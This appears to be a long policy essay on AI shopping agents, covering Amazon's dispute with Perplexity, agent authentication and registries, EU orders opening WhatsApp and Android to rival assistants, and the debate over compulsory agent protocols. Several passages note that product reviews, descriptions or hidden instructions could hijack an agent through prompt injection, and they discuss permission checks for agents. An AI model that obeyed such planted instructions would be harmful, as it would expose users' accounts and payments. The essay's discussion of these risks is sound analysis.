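If Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, its users did, and they are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asks what this means for those users. He worries that people could face serious legal trouble for ordinary activities if every website's ban on agents is enforceable, but he also understands why the law might support a site that has clearly banned them.

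Amazon is still turning away some agents from other companies. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the places where Muse could shop. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see users' passwords or payment methods and that these go into secure storage.

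### How an agent can identify itself

Websites have traditionally recognized software by its user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot, though any program can send any name. Many sites also publish a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may fetch which pages, but compliance is voluntary.

Signed requests are harder to fake. In Web Bot Auth, Cloudflare's scheme, an agent signs each request with a secret key, much as a carrier signs a caller's number under STIR/SHAKEN. The site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator posts on its own domain. Because the signature covers the site's name and soon expires, someone who copies it can't use it elsewhere or for long.

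The holder of a valid key may still be a fraudster, so some sites also rely on registries, which are published lists of agent operators that someone has vetted. A site can admit everyone on the list without investigating each one. Cloudflare keeps such a list for the sites it protects, which make up about a fifth of the web. The list saves a small shop a lot of work, but it also gives Cloudflare considerable influence over which agents can move around the internet.

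Card networks have similar schemes, with the advantage of existing contracts with banks and merchants. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth, in October 2025. An agent that Visa has approved can include in its signed request whether it is browsing or paying and whether the shopper is an existing customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the shopper's card number with a token that works only for a particular agent and within limits the shopper has set.

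Proving that the principal authorized a purchase takes another step. In AP2, the payment protocol, the principal can sign a digital statement called a mandate. The chair buyer's purchasing manager might sign one that allows up to 200 chairs at no more than $150 each, with delivery by February 5. The supplier could check that nobody had altered the mandate and that the order met its terms. The supplier would still need to know that the signing key belonged to the manager and that her employer had authorized her to spend that much. It could establish both when the firm opened its trade account.

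Platforms want this information for good reasons. A site that can tell agents apart can limit one that sends too many requests, cut off one that commits fraud, and know which company to blame when an order goes wrong. But a site can use the same label to block every agent that competes with its own, or to show agents higher prices than it shows people. Perplexity had little to gain by identifying the Assistant to a retailer that had already said it would refuse access. A rule that made agents identify themselves, without requiring sites to admit them, would mostly make agents easier to exclude.

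### The case for a right to send an agent

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose to settle both matters together. They argue that existing law and terms of service give platforms almost unlimited discretion to block agents, often secretly, and that developers respond by disguising their agents better. Both sides spend money on this contest without benefiting the public.

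They defend three principles:

- *Delegation*: a person who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking.
- *Transparency*: agents should identify their purpose and the principal who authorized them, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents.
- *Proportional restriction*: platforms should restrict agents only to address concrete harms, by the least restrictive means available.

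The argument for delegation starts from an old idea about authority. Someone sent to collect a parcel for another person needs no entitlement of their own, because they are only exercising the one that person already has. Pattison and colleagues think an agent that buys what its user could have bought is in the same position.

They also argue that rules written for earlier bots don't suit agents. Most of those bots did things no human visitor could do, such as copying an entire catalog, and many worked for companies hoping to profit at the site's expense. A developer can restrict an agent to tasks its user could do in person. Such an agent could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or cancel a subscription for someone who otherwise wouldn't have bothered. It could also make two rival services work together without either company's agreement.

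Amazon can answer the argument about delegation by saying that its customers agreed to terms that exclude unauthorized agents, so their right to shop never included a right to send one. Ordinary shops, too, may usually refuse to deal with a customer's representative. Pattison and colleagues are therefore asking for a new right that would override some contracts. They have to justify it by its benefits to consumers, because the comparison with older kinds of delegation is not enough on its own.

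Their best argument is the imbalance in bargaining power. A customer can't negotiate Amazon's conditions, and if most large shops adopted the same ban, people who wanted to use an agent would have nowhere to use it. The argument is much weaker against a small furniture supplier with dozens of competitors, because buyers can take their agents elsewhere.

### What platforms would lose

Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. But Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which it began testing in April 2025, buys items from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. Some small shops complained in early 2026 that Amazon had listed their products without asking them, though they could opt out.

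The objections may still be right despite the inconsistency. An agent with access to a customer's account can see past orders, addresses and saved cards, and a criminal who takes control of the agent can use them. An agent on a marketplace is also exposed to prompt injection, since almost anyone can write a product description or a review there. Amazon's security evidence didn't persuade the Ninth Circuit, but the court was judging one product on an early record. These risks would justify requiring the customer to confirm unusual purchases, or excluding an agent that had leaked passwords. It is harder to see how they justify excluding every outside agent, including one more secure than the customer's own browser.

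Fraud is a similar case. Retailers look for stolen cards partly by watching how a visitor types and moves the mouse, and an honest agent can look much like a thief's automated script. Signed requests would help retailers tell the two apart. A retailer therefore has a strong argument for refusing anonymous agents, but a weaker one for refusing agents that identify themselves and are backed by a company.

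Server load could become a serious cost. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visitors a day who each view 10 pages, for a total of 100,000 page views. If a tenth of them switch to agents that each load 200 pages to compare products, the total rises to 290,000 with no extra orders. American courts have sometimes protected sites from this burden. In 2000 a federal judge stopped an auction-comparison company from using software that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, treating the activity as trespass on eBay's computers. But California's highest court later required proof of damage or impairment in a case about mass emails, and Pattison and colleagues say such claims remain rare and difficult. A site could also limit the number of requests, charge for heavy use, or offer agents a compact data feed that costs less to serve than full web pages.

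Amazon also says that agents interfere with its relationship with its customers. It told reporters that they skip the personalized parts of its pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon sued partly over this loss of a tailored experience. A customer who chooses an agent has presumably decided to do without that experience. Amazon talks less about its advertising income, which agents threaten if they ignore the products that sellers pay to promote in search results. Its advertising business earned about $56 billion in 2024.

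Under the rule that Pattison and colleagues propose, lost advertising probably wouldn't count as a concrete harm that justifies blocking an agent. Retailers could respond by raising prices or charging agents for access, so shoppers might pay for some of the convenience indirectly. The digital rights group EFF, on the other hand, warns that a broad hacking law would let companies cut off tools that help people compare prices. Both effects are plausible, but agents still place too few orders for anyone to measure either.

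### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

EU competition law can sometimes require a dominant company to deal with its rivals, and the European Commission has used it to get AI assistants back onto WhatsApp. Many people had been texting chatbots such as ChatGPT there. In 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses. A shop could still use AI to answer its own customers, but an AI company could no longer offer a general-purpose assistant, which left Meta's own as the only one available.

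After the Commission began investigating, Meta offered to let rivals return for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

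This was an interim measure, a temporary order meant to prevent damage that a final decision would come too late to repair. The Commission had not used its power to issue such orders since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The Commission has not yet made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

Meta said it would appeal. It called the order overreach, saying it let OpenAI and other very large companies freely use a product that many European businesses pay for. Meta had also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the strain they put on its systems justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments in the full decision it published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

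Meta has a point about price. Restoring the free access that AI companies had before the ban was a sensible way for the Commission to hold the market steady for a while, but it doesn't establish a fair long-term price. It is also debatable whether rivals need WhatsApp, since anyone can install ChatGPT's own app. The Commission was concerned that people might settle on whichever assistant was already in the app they use all day, and that rivals who lost them at this stage might not win them back.

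The Commission's order applies to one company that had shut rivals out of a service where it offered a competing product. It doesn't give agents a general right to enter other companies' systems. It is also separate from Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act, which requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with competing messaging services.

### AI assistants on Android

The Commission went into much more detail about Google's Android, the operating system on about 60% of European users' phones. Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' services free access to the same operating system features that its own services use. The Commission opened proceedings on January 27, 2026, to specify what this requires for AI services, published draft measures in April, and adopted a binding decision on July 16.

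Google's assistant, Gemini, could do things on an Android phone that an assistant the user had installed could not. The decision covers 11 features, which European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups by purpose:

- *Starting the assistant*, by holding the home button or saying a wake word.
- *Understanding the user's situation*, from sensors, the screen, and data that apps have stored on the phone.
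- *Taking action*, in other apps and in the phone's settings.
- *Using the phone's resources*, including AI models that run on the device and the ability to keep working in the background.

Screen automation is the most powerful of these for an agent that buys things. The assistant opens an app in a hidden window and operates it as a person would, so it can read a shopping list in one app and order each item in another while the user does something else.

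Google must give rivals access as effective as its own, without charging them or adding needless steps for users. It must also supply documentation and let developers test their products. When Gemini gets a new function in one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time. These requirements combine a duty to connect with the kind of disclosure the FCC once required of telephone companies, but they don't prescribe a common protocol.

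Most of the features are due in the next major version of Android, by August 1, 2027. Support for several assistants listening for their own wake words at once is due a year later. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the procedure itself doesn't provide for fines, though the decision is legally binding. Alphabet, Google's parent company, challenged the Commission in the EU's General Court on September 28. Digital Policy Alert lists the case under the Android decision.

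Google had warned in January that further rules would compromise users' privacy and security. The risk is real, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could see a bank balance or a medical message and act on it. If someone tricked that assistant with a hidden instruction, the damage could spread well beyond one app. Phone makers normally keep apps apart for this reason, and each additional company with such broad access gives attackers another target.

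But Gemini poses the same kind of risk, and users have already had to trust Google with it. A regulator therefore has to decide whether a rival can meet the same standard. For five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation, Google may admit only services that meet objective privacy and security conditions. Google and independent third parties will certify these services, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Users must also consent. This resembles the FCC's certification of telephone equipment, though an assistant is harder to test than a modem.

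Google could also use the conditions to delay competitors. It will write the draft terms, due by February 1, 2027, and must start accepting applications that May. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* observes that the final decision returns to Google some of the control the April draft had taken away. That may make phones safer, but Google will help judge companies that want to replace its own assistant.

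Other critics object to the scope of the measures. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from a Washington think tank, complains that the Commission is using operating-system rules to promote competition in the separate market for AI services. This is a weak reading of Article 6(7), which exists to help other services that depend on the operating system. Apple, which must follow the same article on iPhones, objected that the draft would let rivals use features for purposes the gatekeeper doesn't pursue itself. That is a more serious security concern, since a company may have tested a feature only for its own uses. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, answers the wider complaint by pointing out that ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

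### Does the Digital Markets Act reach standalone agents?

The Android decision opens the phone to rival assistants, but it binds only Google, not the shops whose apps those assistants will try to use. The Commission has also designated Amazon's marketplace as a gatekeeper service, but Article 6(7) applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants, so Perplexity could not use it to make Amazon accept orders from Comet in Europe. Article 6(9) lets users authorize a third party to receive their data from a gatekeeper continuously and free of charge. European law might therefore let an agent read a customer's order history without giving it the right to place orders.

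In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a study for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Bostoen and Krämer (2025) examined how well the Digital Markets Act would cope with agents. They worried that existing gatekeepers would shut agents out and that successful agents would become gatekeepers themselves.

They found the act surprisingly well suited to preventing exclusion, at least on phones, because its rules on interoperability, default settings and uninstalling apps already apply to operating systems. The Android decision a year later supports this finding. The Amazon dispute shows its limit, because the obstacle there is a shop rather than an operating system.

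The danger that agents will become gatekeepers is further off. If millions of people let one company's agent choose where they shop, a furniture maker that the agent never recommends could lose most of its customers without knowing why. The agent's developer could favor its own products or sell the top recommendation. Requiring platforms to let agents in would make this more likely if it helped one agent become dominant, so lawmakers would have to watch agent developers as well as platforms.

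The act might cover such an agent as a "virtual assistant", which it defines broadly as software that handles requests and, based on them, provides access to other services or controls devices. Bostoen and Krämer think an AI agent can plausibly fit this definition. The Commission must also designate the company as a gatekeeper for that service. A company is presumed to qualify if, among other things, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Google's designation in 2023 covered Android, Search and Chrome, but not Gemini.

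An agent's business users are hard to count. A shop that signs a contract to appear in the agent's results clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a shop does when the agent merely visits its website, since that shop may never have heard of the agent's developer. If such shops count, a popular agent would quickly pass the threshold of 10,000. If they don't, it could steer an enormous amount of trade while staying below it. Bostoen and Krämer recommend that the EU clarify this, and think new legislation would eventually provide more certainty than stretching a category that lawmakers wrote with voice assistants in mind.

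## Should one common agent protocol be compulsory?

The European Commission's Android decision opens parts of Google's operating system to rival assistants but leaves companies free to choose their own message formats. Lawmakers could go further and require every agent that buys or sells to use the same protocol. Whether such a law is needed depends partly on how close companies have come to a common protocol on their own.

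### What companies have agreed on so far

A2A had more than 50 partners at launch, as Rijo recounts, and more than 100 two months later, when Google handed it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Google named Amazon's cloud division and Cisco among the newest partners. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block had founded within the Linux Foundation eight months earlier. MCP, Anthropic's protocol for tools and data, was already there. More than 150 organizations now back A2A, and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it directly, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

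Competitors have also adopted each other's work without any regulator telling them to. OpenAI added Anthropic's MCP to its developer tools in March 2025 and to ChatGPT's developer mode that September, and later wrote an extension to the protocol with Anthropic, as *MCP vs A2A in 2026* describes.

Companies can back a protocol with little effort, so figures on use matter more, and for A2A they are modest. veda.ng, an individual's website, lists 328 million downloads of MCP's Python package and 14 million of A2A's. These counts don't measure users, because automated systems account for many of the downloads and many developers receive MCP bundled with other software. According to a picture caption in Rijo's guide, only five of 22 AI firms use A2A. Without the names of the 22 firms or a definition of use, this figure is weak evidence.

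Reports from users are more informative. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A for three of their assistant's specialist agents so that they wouldn't have to design a separate interface for each. They found that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about sources for someone else to check the answer, and they later had three more problems in production. They would still choose it again, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. But these agents all belonged to one company, so this was an easier test than a sale between strangers.

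Companies have agreed much less on protocols for shopping and payment. The French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) describes most of the rival protocols in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, an opinion on the market for AI agents.

| Protocol | What it covers | Who developed it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Shopping, from catalog to checkout | Google, with partners including Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour, Visa and Stripe |
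| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Shopping, from catalog to checkout | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that a principal authorized a payment | Google |
| x402 | Payment in cryptocurrency | Coinbase |
| Agent Pay for Machines | Payment between agents | Mastercard |

UCP and ACP do the same job in different ways. A shop that uses UCP posts a file on its website listing the services it offers and the payments it accepts. A shop that uses ACP applies to join a program and then regularly sends in its catalog. Both protocols can run over MCP, so a shop that supports both can reuse some of its work. Stripe, a payments company, is involved in both, which suggests that it doesn't expect either to win soon.

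Agent protocols can multiply quickly within one industry, as they have in advertising. In a French skincare company's recent American television campaign, one firm's buying agents dealt with another's selling agents using the Ad Context Protocol, according to EMARKETER's *Agentic ad buying takes shape as standards and expectations emerge*. The industry's standards body has a different protocol for real-time bidding and has since launched another set of protocols for managing campaigns. Digiday's *IAB Tech Lab accelerates push to make agentic AI more practical* describes the result as an increasingly fragmented market.

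### The standards bodies

Traditional standards organizations are moving more slowly. When two engineers held an informal session on agents at an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) meeting in Montreal, about 125 people attended in person and roughly as many joined online. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a post one of the engineers wrote for the IETF blog that January, still left open how agents should find each other, prove their permissions and keep people involved. The next step was to draft a charter for a working group, which would then have to write the standard.

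In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2026), Oxford computer scientists Samuele Marro and Philip Torr recommend taking part in several such efforts, including a community group on agent protocols at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which standardizes web technology. Anyone can join a W3C community group, but its reports are not official W3C standards. In China, developers started the Agent Network Protocol in 2024. It gives each agent an identifier that other agents can check without relying on a central registry. If a country made A2A compulsory, its companies might therefore still build adapters for Chinese suppliers.

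The US government has chosen to support the development of agent standards rather than make one compulsory. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative that supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that a fragmented market could slow adoption. It also lists American dominance in AI among the initiative's aims, which other governments may weigh before adopting the results.

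Three days later, the acting director of the NIST center in charge defended the voluntary approach at a summit in India. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports him saying that brake lights are red because industry agreed on a standard with NIST's help, not because the government ordered it. But federal safety rules have required red brake lights since the late 1960s, and those rules drew on standards that automotive engineers had already written. In this example, the government waited for a good voluntary standard and then made it compulsory.

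### The argument for compulsion

If ten buyers and ten suppliers each use their own format, they need 100 adapters to connect everyone, one for each pair. If all 20 companies support a common format, they need only 20 interfaces. An eleventh supplier would have to build ten adapters without the common format, but only one interface with it. Companies described a real version of this problem to the French authority, saying that each agent had to learn every shop's checkout and each shop had to build a connection for every popular agent.

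Companies may not settle on a common protocol by themselves, even when all of them would gain from one. Each developer would like its own format to win, and shops may wait because committing early could leave them with a format that loses. A company with many users may also prefer to stay incompatible so that smaller rivals can't offer access to its network. Katz and Shapiro identified this motive in markets where, as with telephones, a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A legal deadline for adopting a common protocol would end the waiting.

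Most companies that answered the French authority's consultation were more worried that a dominant company, or a small group that included one, could take control of a protocol and impose its terms on everyone else. Some online retailers said that whoever controlled the technical standard would control the whole sector. People in advertising have raised the same worry. In PPC Land's *Ad tech industry debates agentic AI protocol amid transparency concerns*, one critic asks whether the group of companies behind the new standards is gaining too much power, and whether a body with less at stake should write them.

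These protocols are open source, so anyone unhappy with the owner's decisions can copy the code and start a rival version, but that version is useful only if shops support it. If 100,000 shops support Google's UCP and none supports the copy, an agent developer has to follow Google's version to deal with those shops, even if it dislikes the latest change.

But making a protocol compulsory doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. If the law required every shop to use UCP, Google's influence over it would matter far more than it does today. Lawmakers would have to regulate how the protocol changes as well as who uses it. Moving a protocol to a foundation helps, because no company can then change it alone. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both founders of the Agentic AI Foundation, and A2A came from Google. The rules could still suit the largest AI companies better than small shops.

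A common protocol would also do little about the lock-in created by stored user data. The longer someone uses an agent, the more it stores about that person's preferences, past corrections and permissions. The French authority points out that this makes changing agents harder. A shopper whose agent fully supports A2A may still keep it because a new one would have to learn all this again. Portable user data would help that shopper more than a common protocol would.

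### What the French authority recommended

The French authority found a concentrated market. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world's AI agent sector in May 2026, according to figures from the data company Sensor Tower cited in PPC Land's *France flags lock in risk*. The authority counts ordinary chatbots as agents, so the 84% is not a share of purchases. Agents that complete a purchase were not yet available in France when the authority published its opinion.

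Respondents told the authority that the industry had not settled on a standard, though MCP and AP2 seemed to be the most widely adopted and UCP was gaining quickly. The authority thought new companies still had a real chance to enter agent commerce, because nobody was yet strong enough to keep them out.

Two of the six recommendations in *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's English summary, concern protocols. In Recommendation 5, the Autorité asks companies that own both agents and other digital services to let competitors' agents work with those services, and to let users change agents without losing much information or functionality. In Recommendation 6, it calls for companies to develop commerce standards through "transparent, open and collaborative processes" so that no dominant company has excessive influence, and it favors open-source solutions and as much openness as security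 allows.

Neither recommendation is binding, and the authority did not ask for a compulsory protocol. It wants governments to enforce existing laws fully and to try guidelines or structured consultations before passing new ones. It thinks any legislation that proves necessary should come from the European Union. The authority reasoned that lawmaking is too slow for this technology, and that competition officials had shown in the WhatsApp case that they could act within months. The great majority of the about 40 respondents also wanted a stable legal framework, which is not surprising because many of them would have had to comply with any new rules.

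This approach would leave shops with only competition law to rely on if Google or OpenAI ran a commerce protocol in a closed way, because Recommendation 6 would give them nothing to enforce. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors help somewhat. Under them, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, access is available on fair terms, and nobody has to comply with it. Because of the last condition, competition law treats voluntary standards differently from compulsory ones. Companies can ignore a voluntary standard they dislike, which gives its authors a reason to keep it useful.

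### The risk of freezing an early design

A law passed in late 2025 that named version 0.3 of A2A would have been out of date within months, because version 1.0, published in March 2026, broke compatibility with it. A2A's developers had tagged its first release in May 2025, and by November 2026 version 1.1 was nearly ready. MCP has changed just as much. Its July 2026 specification was the largest revision since its launch and made the protocol stateless at its core, according to Everything-PR's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. In a stateless protocol, each request carries what the server needs, so the server doesn't have to remember earlier ones.

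Agent protocols can change faster than regulators act. The Commission's Android case will take about 18 months from its opening to the main deadline. That is fast for a regulator, but A2A went from its first release to an incompatible successor in about half that time.

American health care shows how long updating a compulsory message format can take. Since 2003, insurers and providers that send claims electronically have generally had to use formats the federal government selected, which spared clinics from supporting a different electronic form for every insurer. But the government adopted an updated version only in 2009 and required its use from 2012. Nine years between versions may be tolerable for insurance claims, which change slowly, but it would be far too long for agents, whose developers are still discovering what the messages need to contain.

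Instead of naming a fixed version, a legislature could require whichever version a recognized standards body currently publishes. It could also copy the wiretapping law CALEA, under which a carrier that follows an industry standard counts as complying but can choose another method. Either approach would keep the rule more current than a fixed text would. But the first would let a private body change companies' legal duties by releasing a new version, so the government would need a way to reject harmful changes.

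Cost is another concern. Several companies told the French authority that existing rules on AI are expensive to comply with and favor large firms. Suppose certification for a compulsory protocol costs $40,000. That is 20% of a year's revenue from agents' orders for a small furniture maker that takes $200,000 in such orders, but 0.02% for a retailer that takes $200 million. The authority also found that common open-source protocols help small shops, since they no longer need a separate connection for each agent. A voluntary standard can give them that benefit without the certification fee.

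### Governments have backed both losers and winners

People who oppose compulsory protocols often cite the early internet. In the late 1970s, the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computers. Its committees spent years on designs and then found many of them impractical to build. The engineers behind TCP/IP, the protocols the internet now uses, tested working software as they went and let anyone propose a change. The essay *AI agent protocol wars* (hungyichen.pages.dev) argues that the agent protocols MCP and A2A are developing the same way TCP/IP did.

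The US government is one of the world's largest buyers, but it could not make OSI, a weak standard, succeed by requiring it. In 1988, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, issued a rule requiring federal agencies to buy networking products that met the OSI standards, starting in 1990. Agencies kept using TCP/IP because it worked and more products supported it, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

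But the government had helped TCP/IP too. The Defense Department paid for much of its development and ordered every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, to switch to it by January 1, 1983. The order succeeded partly because engineers had already tested TCP/IP for several years and partly because the order covered a single network that the department controlled. This deadline is also part of the history of TCP/IP, which officials and AI companies at the summit in India praised as a model of open standards.

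Mobile phones are a better example for supporters of compulsion. In 1987, European governments agreed to reserve radio frequencies for one digital system, which became GSM. Customers could travel across Europe with one phone, and manufacturers could build for one large market. The United States let carriers choose, and for years Americans had phones that worked on one carrier's network but not on another's. But the American approach also gave Qualcomm a market in which to prove its rival technology, CDMA. The next generation of networks used forms of CDMA in both Europe and America. If every country had required GSM alone, that improvement might have come later.

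David Clark, one of the internet's architects, described a window for writing standards that opens once researchers understand a problem well and closes when companies have invested too much to change. GSM's designers were digitizing telephone calls, which people had made for a century, whereas designers of agent protocols are standardizing negotiations that have barely begun. Only a tiny share of online orders comes from agents, and most of those bypass commerce protocols. Large companies are meanwhile investing quickly, so the window for agents may close before anyone knows what the standard should contain. That risk gives governments a good reason to join the technical work now, but a poor reason to choose the winning protocol.

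### Could AI models translate between formats?

Marro and Torr give a reason to think a common format matters less than it used to. A language model can read the documentation for two systems, work out which fields correspond, and write code to convert one format into the other. If a company offers no interface for software, an agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of how well agents complete tasks on websites, the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. Marro and Torr conclude that connecting any two digital services will become cheap and very hard to prevent.

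AI models could greatly reduce the savings from a common format. Suppose a programmer charges $5,000 to write an adapter or an interface. The 100 adapters in the earlier example would cost $500,000, and 20 interfaces to a common format would cost $100,000, so the common format would save $400,000. If an AI model can do each job for $20, the adapters cost $2,000 and the interfaces $400. The common format then saves only $1,600, which would hardly justify a law. Companies would also have to repair the adapters whenever a format changed, and agents that navigate web pages use far more computing power than agents that connect directly. But models can do much of the repair work too, and their prices have been falling.

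Errors are a more serious weakness. Suppose a buyer wants 200 chairs, but the supplier's quantity field counts cartons of two. An adapter that copies the number 200 into that field would order 400 chairs. Both messages would be valid, so neither system would report a problem. Marro and Torr acknowledge this danger, which they call silent data corruption. Even one such mistake in 1,000 orders would mean 50 wrong orders a year for a company that places 50,000.

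Companies can reduce the risk by having a model write an adapter once, testing it on sample orders, and then running the same code every time. An agent that translates each message afresh might handle the cartons correctly in one order but not the next. Before paying, the buyer can also ask the supplier to confirm the total. If the buyer expected $28,400, a total of $56,800 would expose the mistake.

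A compulsory A2A would not prevent this error, because A2A has no quantity field. To prevent it, lawmakers would have to standardize the meaning of quantities, prices and delivery terms in each trade. Businesses have tried to do this for decades with standardized electronic order forms, yet large retailers still issue their own guides to how suppliers must fill them in. Lawmakers could most easily mandate the outer format of a message, but models can also translate that part most easily.

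Fixed formats have their clearest advantage in security. Ordinary software that expects a number in a price field will reject a sentence telling it to reveal a password, while a model that translates messages is open to prompt injection. An agent that translates between many services may also hold login details for all of them, which makes it more valuable to a thief. Marro and Torr propose three protections: a signed document listing what the agent may do, a program that checks each action against that document, and a way to stop or reverse the agent's work. They say the checking program is the hardest part, because it has to be fast without constantly interrupting the user with false alarms.

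Translation also requires access, which a platform can try to deny. Marro and Torr argue that a closed platform gains little by hiding its interface, because a capable agent can do anything on a computer that a person can. That may be true technically, but Amazon can still block agents it detects and sue their developers. Cheap adapters therefore weaken the case for a common standard much more than the case for a duty to connect.

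Marro and Torr don't claim that translation makes rules or standards unnecessary. They expect legislation to come too late to stop some companies from becoming entrenched, and see agents as a way to give people more choice in the meantime. They also want companies to keep developing open protocols, with adapters between them to guard against fragmentation. They warn that if one company's agents did most of the translating, customers could become dependent on that company.

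### Making a dominant company publish its protocols

Governments can also require one powerful company to disclose its protocol without making everyone else use it. The European Commission did this to Microsoft in 2004. Almost every office computer ran Windows, and Microsoft also sold software for the servers that let office workers share files and printers. Competitors' servers could not work with Windows computers as well as Microsoft's did, because Microsoft withheld details of the protocols that connected them.

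The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to offer competitors complete and accurate documentation on reasonable terms. Microsoft did not have to reveal its source code, the instructions that make up the program. Competitors learned which messages to send and what the replies meant, then wrote their own software to do the same work.

Getting usable documentation took much longer than 120 days. The Commission found Microsoft's first versions inadequate and imposed a further penalty of €280.5 million in 2006. Microsoft lost its main court challenge in 2007 and that October agreed to provide the information for a single payment of €10,000, with a separate royalty for anyone who wanted to use its patents. The developers of Samba, free software that lets other systems share files with Windows computers, obtained the documents that December, nine years after Sun Microsystems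 made the original complaint. Microsoft remained very strong in servers, so the order is better evidence that regulators can open a protocol than that opening one will restore competition.

This remedy fits some agent disputes well. A developer might build a popular private extension to A2A or UCP, let its own agents use every feature, and give competitors an incomplete description. Requiring full disclosure would fix this without forcing small suppliers to adopt anything or freezing the design. The requirement would need a deadline, a price limit, and an independent engineer to test whether an outsider could build working software from the documents. The Commission's Android decision, which includes a similar duty, took less than six months because the Commission did not first have to prove an abuse under the Digital Markets Act.

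However, the specifications for A2A, MCP, UCP and ACP are already public, so disclosure adds nothing to them. Better documents would not help a shop that can't reach ChatGPT's users because OpenAI has not admitted it to its shopping program.

### Is there a bottleneck?

Local telephone networks were a bottleneck because a second set of wires was extremely expensive and most households used only one company. A competitor that couldn't connect to the existing network couldn't offer a useful service.

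No agent protocol has that kind of power today. A supplier can support both UCP and ACP on the same server, and a buying agent can try one and then the other. According to the French authority, people often use several AI agents, though moving information between them is still difficult. The three leading developers have a very large combined share, but they compete with each other, and smaller companies can use the Agentic AI Foundation's protocols. Requiring one protocol now would impose the burdens of telephone regulation even though there is no monopoly like the one that justified them.

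Even if all agents use the same protocol, bottlenecks may still form, because companies that control popular phones, office software or shopping sites can decide which agents reach their users.

Registries deserve more attention than they get. A2A still has no standard one, though the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations* includes plans to combine the various efforts to build one. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) observes that business software companies have experience helping services find each other, but also an obvious interest in deciding how agent registries work. If most buying agents looked for chairs in one company's registry, a supplier missing from it would lose most of its agent orders no matter how many protocols it supported. Joining a second registry that few buyers used would not solve the problem.

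Telephone law offers a narrower remedy for this than a compulsory protocol. Telephone companies compete for customers but all need numbers from the same limited supply, so the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the FCC to have impartial organizations administer the numbers and make them available equitably. A similar rule for a dominant agent registry could require its operator to set fair conditions for listing and explain any removals. Suppliers and buyers could still use whichever protocol worked best for them.

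## Could an inspector reconstruct a deal from what the protocols record?

A common protocol would make it easier for agents to trade, but it might not make it easier for an outsider, such as a judge, an auditor or an official, to check what they did. American agency law suggests some of the questions an inspector would ask. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarizes that law as requiring a human agent to act loyally, stay within the authority the principal has given, keep the principal's confidences and deal candidly. An inspector could ask whether the chair buyer's agent did all this, and whether the supplier's agent told it the truth.

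### What goes wrong when agents trade

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and live music, at the lowest price. The customers' agents could search, send messages and pay, while the businesses' agents answered questions and made offers. When the search tool returned the three best matches, the better models got customers close to the best possible result.

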